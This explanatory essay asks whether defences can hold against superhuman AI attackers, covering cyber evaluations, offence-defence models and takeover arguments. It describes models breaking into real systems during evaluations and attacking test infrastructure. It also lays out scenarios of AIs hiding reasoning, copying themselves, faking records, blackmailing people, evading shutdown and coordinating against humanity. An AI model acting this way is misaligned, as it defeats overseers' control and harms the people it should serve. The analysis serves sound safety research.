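# Superhuman AI Attackers and Human Defences: Can Defence Keep Pace, and Where Is It Weakest?

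## What it means for an attacker to be superhuman

A superhuman AI attacker is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a person using one, that carries out some part of an attack better than the best human experts can. The subject covers computer security, biology, the study of persuasion and military strategy. Defences in these fields developed against human opponents, who tire, need years of training and can work on only a few targets at a time. The question is whether these defences could stop an opponent without those limits, with or without AI on the defender's side, and which of them would fail first.

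According to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, in September 2026 an attacker directing hundreds of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps by themselves) broke into the print servers of 11 organisations in 26 seconds. In the fastest case, the attacker took full control of the victim's network within five minutes. PaperCut, which makes the print software, had published its security advisory five days earlier. But a fix protects only the machines where it is installed, and a large organisation can take weeks to install it on all of them.

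An attacker is whoever tries to breach, harm or take over something, and a defender is whoever protects it. The attacker may be a person using AI or an AI pursuing its own aims.

### Four ways of exceeding people

AI attacks work by optimisation, which means searching many possible actions for those that score best on a goal. A program trying to enter a network takes a step, checks whether it got closer, and uses the result to choose the next step. The search goes further when the program proposes good steps, can try many of them, and can tell clearly whether each one worked. Feedback is very clear in hacking, where a stolen password either works or fails, but it is slow and uncertain for a forged letter meant to start a quarrel between two governments.

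A system is superhuman at a task if it is better than the best human experts. It can be better in four ways, which people often confuse. Quality means finding lines of attack that the experts would have missed. Speed means taking the same steps in less time, number means running many copies at once, and cost means paying less for each attempt. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Ordinary organisations can also have one of these advantages without another. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, mentions the company Target, which was probably much smarter than any individual at arranging for someone to be on hand to respond quickly, although setting that up may have taken it months or years.

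The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured AI attacks on simulated company networks. The hardest of these, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

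Judging whether the models attacked at superhuman speed would require knowing how long an expert human team takes on the same target. The five months AISI spent building the network don't tell us that. The test conditions also favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

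The price is the firmer finding, and it matters because an attacker can turn one kind of advantage into another. At the median cost, a hundred attempts on a network like this would come to $16,800. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%, so cheap repetition can make up for a lack of skill. The true figure would be lower because copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so real attempts are not fully independent. An attacker can also pay for speed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster for double the price.

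Outside the laboratory, AI seems so far to have helped attackers work faster, more cheaply and in greater numbers more than it has improved the quality of their attacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent at lower cost. It added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

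### The strongest models of late 2026

AI systems have shown more quality in the laboratory than in recorded attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. In expert-led tests, the model discovered zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. However, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, and on none in the top, "Elite" class. The *International AI Safety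 Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Newer models have overtaken that report's February figures, but the unevenness is a good reason to judge each domain separately.

### Three match-ups

The claim that AI beats human defenders means little unless we know what tools the defenders had. AI may face unaided people, people with weaker AI, or people whose AI is as good as the attacker's or better.

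Results against unaided people show how exposed an organisation would be if attackers adopted AI and its defenders did not. Zero Energy is an extreme case because nobody was watching the network, so the models faced only what its defenders had set up beforehand. A win there does not settle what would happen against an assisted defender, meaning a human who also uses AI.

Many assisted defenders will have a weaker system than their attackers, sometimes because access to stronger ones is restricted. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable, which is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos, which is available to organisations that apply and pass verification. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, and warned that its safety checks could interrupt legitimate defensive work.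 Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, have no such restrictions once somebody has removed their safeguards. A school's technician could therefore find that a commercial model refuses a request that the attacker's model carries out.

When defenders have better AI than attackers, their advantage is mostly a lead in time. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since, matching an open-weight model from the autumn with a closed one from June. Defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws first. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying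 that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

Even with equal AI, though, attackers and defenders may not be evenly matched. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, has argued that attackers can optimise their tools for a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while defensive work often has no clear point at which it has succeeded. A failed attack may also do the attacker little harm, but defenders act on live systems, where a bad patch can bring down the service it was supposed to protect. Chismon wrote that a person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The argument applies most strongly to repairs on running networks. It is weaker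 for unreleased software, because a developer can test a fix on a copy without breaking anything.

### A criminal using AI and a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those of the people who build or run it. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control over AI as a kind of malfunction, separate from malicious use. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against hostile users and against a model's own unauthorised actions. Misaligned AIs and hostile users differ in what they want, where they start from and how strong the model behind the attack is.

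NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. Defenders can guess at blackmailers' targets because they need victims who can pay, and governments can threaten punishment because most human criminals want to stay out of prison. A misaligned AI might not want money or be deterred by punishment, because its aims would depend on what its training happened to produce.

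The criminal also starts outside the developer's systems. To use a leading commercial model for an attack, a criminal must get round its safeguards or else settle for an open model. A misaligned model may already be running on its developer's computers, with permissions people gave it for its work. OpenAI notes that the danger arises during development as well as after release. If the attacker were the newest model in a leading laboratory, everyone else would be defending with weaker AI or with copies of the attacker. Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that wide access to AI would create no balance of power if the AIs were willing to coordinate against people.

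So far the evidence for such behaviour comes from mild cases. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. After one of these incidents, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Taking a forbidden short cut in an exercise is far from seeking power, but it means an intrusion can now happen without any human intending it.

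### Four measures and a house lock

To compare software with biology or war, we need measures that apply to all three. We can introduce the four most important with the example of a burglar and a house lock.

**Headroom** is how far performance in a domain can exceed that of the best humans before it reaches a limit set by the domain. If a skilled locksmith can open a common door lock in a minute, a burglar a thousand times cleverer can save at most that minute, so picking the lock has little headroom. There is much more headroom in working out which houses across a country are empty tonight.

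**Response time** is the time a defender needs to notice an attack, decide what to do, and apply a fix everywhere it is needed. For one broken lock, this may be an afternoon. If a burglar has found a fault in the lock's design, every house with that lock needs the fix, and each stays exposed until its owner applies it.

**Coverage** is the share of possible lines of attack that the defender has closed. A strong front door closes one line of attack on a house, but a burglar could also climb through a window or trick a neighbour into handing over a spare key. Coverage is hard to measure because defenders can count the lines of attack they have closed but not the ones nobody has thought of, which an attacker of superhuman quality may find.

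**Recoverability** is how far the damage of one successful attack can be contained and undone. Insurance can replace a television that a burglar steals, but nothing can bring back a resident he kills. When an attack does irreversible harm, the defender cannot rely on learning from the first failure.

The measures also depend on one another. A building with an open window is easy to enter even if attackers have little headroom to improve at lock-picking, and a slow response matters less if most of the damage can be undone.

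The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance of success. If a burglar needs $50 of tools and time for an even chance against a house whose owner has spent $500 on security, the ratio at that chance is one to ten. The burglar must spend again at the next house, whereas someone who has found a software flaw can often reuse it on thousands of machines at almost no extra cost. Cheaper AI labour can lower both sides' costs, so it shifts the balance only if it lowers one side's costs proportionally more than the other's. The ratio may also change as both sides spend more.

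### Bostrom's list and the four domains

The idea of sorting an AI's dangerous abilities by their use goes back to Bostrom's book, which named six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The uses in the table follow *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group. The last column matches them to the four domains covered here: software, biology, human judgement and military force.

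| Superpower | Use to an AI seeking control | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Software |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support, steering what people do, escaping human control | Human judgement |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Military force, biology |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | All four |
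| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | None directly; raises quality |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover | None directly; pays for speed and number |

Biology has been added to the uses on the list because a new pathogen would be a product of technology research. Bostrom's standard is far higher than the ordinary sense of superhuman, since he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Breaking into one test network in 12 out of 12 attempts falls far short of that standard.

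The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence brings power at all. Bostrom had attributed human dominance to a small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replied, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that AIs no cleverer than people could win by outnumbering them, a danger that would remain even if Davis is right.

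## Arguments about how far intelligence alone can carry an attack

Ernest Davis asks whether greater intelligence brings greater power. This is hard to test directly because nobody has built an AI far cleverer than people at almost every task, so the debate relies on arguments about what such an AI could do. Writers who expect human defences to fail variously cite its better ideas, its greater numbers once copied, or its faster research. Critics reply that defenders would have AI too, and that nobody, however clever, can work out everything by thought alone.

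### Attacks that nobody can list in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the case from better ideas in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. As Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against such an AI to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry's officers could not even have listed the weapons they needed to prepare for, since much of the science behind those weapons did not yet exist. The argument runs roughly as follows:

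1. A superintelligence would understand parts of science and technology that people do not.
2. In those areas it could find strategies that no human can anticipate.
3. Defenders can prepare only for attacks they anticipate.
4. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would therefore win, by a route nobody can name beforehand.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) illustrates the conclusion with the chess program Stockfish. People can predict that Stockfish will beat a human (an "easy call", in Yudkowsky and Soares's terms) but not which moves it will play (a "hard call").

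The result of a chess game against Stockfish is easy to predict because chess leaves a lot of room for better play and both players start with equal forces. In noughts and crosses, a child who knows the right replies can draw against any opponent, however clever. And if Stockfish had only its king left, it could not beat a beginner, because a lone king can never give checkmate. For an attacker, the equivalent of chess pieces is its money, its access and the machines it controls. Kraus similarly objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI named Sable hides its reasoning, steals a copy of itself and gets into biology laboratories. Kraus notes that tighter security could have made each of these steps harder.

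The third premise is the weakest, because some defences work against attacks that nobody has foreseen. A bank that requires two officers in different buildings to approve a transfer does not need to know how a thief might deceive one of them. An offline backup restores data whatever destroyed the original. Such measures make up for poor coverage by limiting the damage or making it recoverable. They also depend on assumptions, such as that the two officers do not rely on the same faulty phone system, and a cleverer attacker might find where those assumptions fail.

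It also matters whether an attack is a new example of a known kind or an entirely new kind. People in computer security expect new zero-days next year, though they can't list them in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about kinds of attack that nobody expects. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026 showed no sign of these, but this is only weak evidence against the argument, because the argument concerns much stronger systems.

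### Winning by numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would beat us, according to AI Frontiers, because it could copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about 20 years to reach adulthood. Holden Karnofsky bases an argument on this advantage in Cold Takes. Because training a model costs far more than running it, he calculates from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's cost estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. If they coordinated against people and found somewhere to run where nobody could switch them off, they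 could come to outnumber and outspend humanity.

Even a large error in the estimate would change the conclusion little. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, there would still be tens of millions of them. The two conditions matter more. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate so that he can explore what would follow, and he leaves their motives for later essays.

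Karnofsky argues that the AIs could avoid shutdown, but grants that once the threat became obvious, people could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore have to behave well until they were ready. Meanwhile, they might recruit or blackmail people into renting property for them, or fake the records of what they were doing on a company's machines. Having many copies helps such a plan but also puts it at risk, because any copy that acts too early could expose the rest. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this kind but doubts they would make the world stop using AI.

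Extra copies also do little to speed up work that has to happen in sequence. If a tenth of a job cannot be split up, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times faster. Copies can easily share the work of searching a million programs for flaws, but they cannot shorten the wait to see whether a cell culture survives. The argument that extra copies help an attacker is therefore strongest for software. A human criminal can also use copies to attack software without any AI conspiracy, as the print-server attack of September 2026 showed.

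### Fast research and slow institutions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, but that human thought, learning and decision-making would not speed up to match. They call this mismatch "asymmetric acceleration".

Their forecast comes from a standard model in the economics of growth:

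growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent on A is negative because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. With these values, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the model, that growth would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

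To show what this would do to institutions, they imagine past events happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. For a defender, this has the same effect as responding more slowly. While a regulator spent two years writing a rule, technology would advance as much as it normally does in 20.

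Slow institutions would lose to attackers only if faster research helped attackers at least as much as defenders. It might not, since the same research would also produce vaccines and safer software. But a small group can use a new weapon as soon as it works, while a new vaccine must pass through regulators, factories and clinics before it protects a population. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers would help with decisions but would not remove the limits of human brains and official timetables. Their argument is therefore most worrying for defences that need many people's consent, and much less so for a software company that can test and ship its own fixes.

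### Defenders with AI of their own

*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in April 2025, is the best-known story of an AI takeover. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the scenario is inconsistent because it has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 but leaves human defences roughly where they are today.

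Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers a case in which defenders gain new powers as well as attackers. Better air filtering might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Software developers with AI as good as the attacker's could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would have a slightly weaker AI to analyse the persuader's messages. These defences need not be perfect, because the risk of an attack partly failing might deter an AI that already held a strong position and had a lot to lose.

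The defence has conditions too. Local authorities must control physical security and must not answer to the attacking AI. The AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan of attack, but asked where the defenders would get loyal AI, since in AI 2027's darker ending nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. In the comments, Abram Demski added that the AIs designing the filters and sensors would belong to the same coalition as the attacker and could deliver poor versions.

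Tom Davidson proposed that an AI's developer could check whether it was holding back by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for theirs. A great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence that it was. Kokotajlo doubted that managers who trusted their AI would ever agree that such a gap proved bad intentions. The check has not been tried at the level of AI they were discussing, but it needs only a capable model and a panel of experts.

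Kokotajlo also thought that defenders six months behind the attacker would probably lose. Davidson replied that new physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, so six months should matter little. A six-month gap could be decisive in software, where an attack can take minutes, but it would matter less to an attacker who first had to build factories. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by a similar margin at hacking.

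Buterin's argument is a good answer to a human criminal, or to one hostile AI among many loyal ones. It fails if the strongest AIs all side against people, which is the case Karnofsky's argument depends on. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared. His question raises a more ordinary problem, which is that people may be able to build a defence but not bother until after the harm.

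### Limits to prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question how far AI can outperform people. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in such tasks comes from randomness in the world, and that the best people are already close to the limit. Researchers can test both predictions with forecasting tournaments and persuasion experiments. Like Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect defenders to use AI.

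Chaos is one reason to expect such limits. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the error starts at e and doubles every d days, it reaches a size E that makes the forecast useless after

T = d × log2(E / e) days.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then extends the useful forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. Greater intelligence can improve the calculation, but someone still has to make the measurements.

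This is a serious obstacle to a plan that depends on a long chain of other people's decisions, but less of one to an attacker who can act, see what happens and adjust. A burglar who can't predict when the owner will come home can post a lookout. An attacker can also choose a plan that works in most of the likely futures. Nobody knows how quickly errors grow in politics or war, so we can use the formula to understand how such a limit would work, but not to calculate where it lies.

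### Luuk's bound on the advantage of intelligence

The time experiments take is another limit. A designer can think of a new molecule in seconds but may wait months to learn whether it is toxic. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would use advanced simulations, get more out of existing data and design its inventions to work despite remaining uncertainty. They add that it would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

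In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tries to calculate how much difference intelligence makes when every idea needs a test. Luuk defines intelligence as skill at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be right, given the same knowledge and computing budget. In the model, an agent chooses from a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive. It picks the best one with probability b and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is b + (1 − b)r.

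For a cleverer agent with b1 and a less clever one with b2, the ratio of these chances is

M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

If every test takes equally long, the cleverer agent reaches its next productive hypothesis M times sooner on average. The table gives M for b1 = 0.9 and b2 = 0.1.

| Productive fraction r | Average tests needed, b1 = 0.9 | Average tests needed, b2 = 0.1 | M |
|---|---|---|---|
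| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | 1.1 | 10 | 9 |

However hard the problem, M can never exceed b1/b2, which is 9 here. The cleverer agent needs about one test in every row. Its lead grows as good ideas become rarer because the other agent wastes more time. If one test takes a month and r is 0.01, the cleverer agent makes its next advance in about five weeks and the other in about nine months. That is a large lead, but defenders still have some weeks to notice.

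Luuk checked the bound in 3,000 simulated searches through a network of hypotheses, some of which become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. In the digital case, the ordinary agent (b = 0.1) took an average of 90.3 units of time to finish and the superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) took 10.5, making it 8.6 times as fast. In the physical case, where each test took 100 times as long, the superintelligent agent was 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one, but even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units, compared with 9.4 in the digital case.

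Luuk then added compulsory authorisation delays at ten points that led to many later hypotheses. In the digital case, a test at one of these points took 20 times as long as usual, and the superintelligent agent's lead fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. In the physical case, with delays of five times the usual length, the lead fell from 8.9 times to 5.5 times.

Luuk concludes that delays are especially effective against a superintelligence, but this is true only in relative terms. In the digital case, the delays added about 56 units to the ordinary agent's time and 41 to the superintelligent agent's. The superintelligent agent's relative speed advantage shrank because it had been wasting hardly any time, so a wait of similar length increased its total time proportionally more. Even with the delays, it finished in 51.5 units, well ahead of the ordinary agent without them. Whether the delays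 help a defender against the superintelligent agent depends on the defender's response time. They would allow a defender who needs 30 units to respond in time, but one who needs 100 would be too late with or without them.

The simulated agents also could not get around the delays, whereas a real attacker would try to. Luuk accepts that approval rules may fail in purely digital settings, where an attacker can bypass them and act before anyone responds. Luuk recommends physical keys and approval by several people for critical actions.

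These results support Luuk's wider case that governments should restrict what AI systems can do and know before trying to limit their intelligence. Luuk describes competence as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions available to the system. Each runs from 0 to 1. With I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.2, competence is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Removing all the intelligence lowers it to 0.3, while halving the control lowers it to 0.2. Control has this large effect because Luuk chose to include C in every term. Luuk presents the sum as an accounting device, not a measured law, so it does more to explain the recommendation than to prove it.

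### Where the bound gives way

One weakness of the bound is that it defines intelligence as a probability, b, which cannot exceed 1. Luuk gives the ordinary agent a b of 0.1, so no attacker can be more than ten times faster. With a b of 0.009, which Luuk calls "naive", the ceiling on the superintelligent agent's lead rises to 100 times, and its simulated lead in the digital case was 54.5 times. Nobody has measured b for a team of human experts, so we cannot tell from the model which ceiling applies to us.

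Both agents also choose from the same pool, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about ideas that are not in the defender's pool. Luuk argues that there is little room for further cleverness, because a perfect chooser finished only 1.02 to 1.12 times sooner than the agent with b = 0.9. But the perfect chooser is also restricted to picking from a given list, running one test at a time and getting only a yes or no from each. The model also leaves out Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, which could run many tests at once.

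The model's most important assumption is that a test takes the same time whoever runs it, which Luuk calls its strongest structural commitment. If the cleverer agent could also test ten times faster, its lead at r = 0.01 would be about 83 times instead of 8.3. Luuk justifies the assumption by arguing that a faster method is itself a hypothesis that must first be tested, but grants that later tests could then become much quicker and that the simulation leaves this out. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use its first experiments to speed up later ones in this way.

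MacAskill and Moorhouse assume nearly the opposite. To allow for laboratories and physical labour, they treat research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C here means thinking and P means physical work and equipment. Ten million times more thinking, with no increase in physical work or equipment, would count as about 80,000 times more research effort. Luuk's model sets a minimum number of tests that no amount of thinking can reduce.

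Historical examples support both sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed 80 years to produce the protein structures that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted in one year. However, AlphaFold learned from structures that people had already worked out in laboratories. Luuk cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more pessimistic model, in which each extra researcher helps less because experiments must happen in sequence, and they concede that a tenfold speed-up is then no longer clear.

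### What evidence would help

Part of the dispute is about definitions, and most of the rest is empirical. If a superintelligence is defined as able to find a way through any defence, then no defence can work, and only the AI's goals can protect people. Luuk accepts that this would follow if every complex system had a flaw leading to critical control and a superintelligence could always find it in time. But Luuk argues that whether such a flaw exists, and whether an attacker can reach it before defenders react, depends on the particular system.

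| Disagreement | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Can AI find kinds of attack that defenders could not have listed? | Exercises in which defenders write down every route they expect before the AI attacks |
| How far can thought replace experiments? | The number of experiments and months per working result in AI-run laboratories, compared with human-run ones |
| Can defenders get AI that is loyal to them? | Davidson's comparison of lists; tests of whether an AI reports flaws that its owners planted |
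| How much is a six-month lead worth? | The time defenders take to install a protection everywhere, compared with the time an attack takes |
| Do authorisation delays hold against AI? | Trials on the same network with and without delays, recording how often the AI gets round them |
| How much headroom is there in forecasting and persuasion? | Contests and experiments that give people and AI the same questions or audiences |

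All of this evidence would come from systems weaker than the ones in dispute. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI people can safely test is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone, much as a spacecraft tested on Earth may still fail near Mars. Kraus doubts that the two situations will be so sharply separated. If abilities grow gradually, defenders will learn something useful about each generation of models from the one before, but after a sudden jump, the earlier results could mislead them.

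## Mathematical models of attack and defence

Experiments can test only the attackers that exist today, but a mathematical model can include a much stronger one. The modeller specifies how each side's effort affects its success, then increases the attacker's abilities and calculates how the outcome changes. The results depend on the assumptions, so they cannot prove that a real network or army would hold, but they can show which attacker advantages a defence could offset with little extra effort and which would overwhelm it.

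### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models a conflict with a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Success can be a probability, an area of captured land or a number of stolen secrets. If A and D both double, F may rise or fall, so equal spending can favour the attacker at one scale and the defender at another. Military writers have often treated the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio instead, so that if $3 million of forces can beat $1 million of defences, $6 million should beat $2 million.

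Scale matters for AI because better tools have much the same effect as more money. A program that finds flaws ten times as efficiently lets its user do ten times as much searching on the same budget, and both attackers and defenders can use it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to zero-days. Suppose a piece of software contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker then finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning the smaller of N and A, and the defender finds min(N, D). A flaw is a zero-day only if the defender has missed it. If the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, the chance that the defender missed any particular flaw is (N − min(N, D)) / N. Multiplying the attacker's discoveries by this chance gives the expected number of zero-days:

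E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table works this out for 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides. The last column belongs to a variation discussed below.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Expected zero-days if 20 flaws are hidden from the defender (added illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 | 9 |
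| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 20 |

At low effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. More searching by both sides at first gives the attacker more zero-days, up to a peak of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this stage "gap exploitation". In the second stage, "defensive saturation", the defender has found so many flaws that the attacker's discoveries increasingly overlap with them, and at 100 the attacker has no zero-days left.

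An attacker who needs only one zero-day can find it with very little effort over most of this range. The effort required is N / (N − D), which is 2 units when the defender has used 50, or 4% of the defender's effort. When the defender has used 90 units, the attacker needs 10, or 11% as much, so a defender who stops at 90% coverage has done most of the work but gained little of the benefit. The attacker needs slightly more effort than the defender only when the defender has found 99 of the 100 flaws.

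The formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. In the extreme case, where both sides run the same program with equal effort and it always finds flaws in the same order, the attacker gets no zero-days.

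### Flaws that the defender cannot find

A superhuman attacker might find flaws that the defender could never find, however much it searched. The last column of the table adds this possibility to Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula by assuming that the defender's tools can find only 80 of the 100 flaws, while the attacker can find all of them.

As before, the expected number of zero-days falls from 25 to 16 as effort rises to 80. Beyond that point the defender has nothing left to find, but the attacker keeps finding more, and the number rises to 20. It stays there however much more effort the defender makes, and saturation never occurs. With only one hidden flaw, the attacker would end up with one zero-day, which may be enough.

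The model therefore supports optimism only if the defender's AI can recognise every kind of flaw that the attacker's AI can. If it can't, running more copies of it would not close the gap, though a stronger system might. This is a smaller version of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about attacks that nobody could have listed. It does not require a superintelligence, since an attacker whose AI is one model generation ahead could have this advantage for a few months.

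Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks that defenders can reach saturation. Its security team fixed 22 flaws in one release after searching with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In a later release, in April 2026, it fixed 271 more found with an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite". Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it expects this to continue because Firefox was designed in modules that people can reason about. It adds that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand.

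The jump from 22 to 271 fits the hidden-flaw version of the model, although Mozilla does not say whether the two searches involved equal effort. An attacker who obtained the stronger model first could have exploited flaws that the defenders' earlier search had missed. After the 271 fixes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may be in code written since April, and so would not be flaws that Mythos missed.

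Published counts of flaws will not settle the question. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) point out in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that software makers need not assign public identifiers to flaws they find themselves. Firefox has also begun to publish separately some flaws that it used to group together. A better test would compare two independent searches of the same code. If each search finds 50 flaws and 25 are common to both, the estimated total is about 100. However, this estimate would leave out any flaw that neither search could find.

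### When growth favours defence in the end

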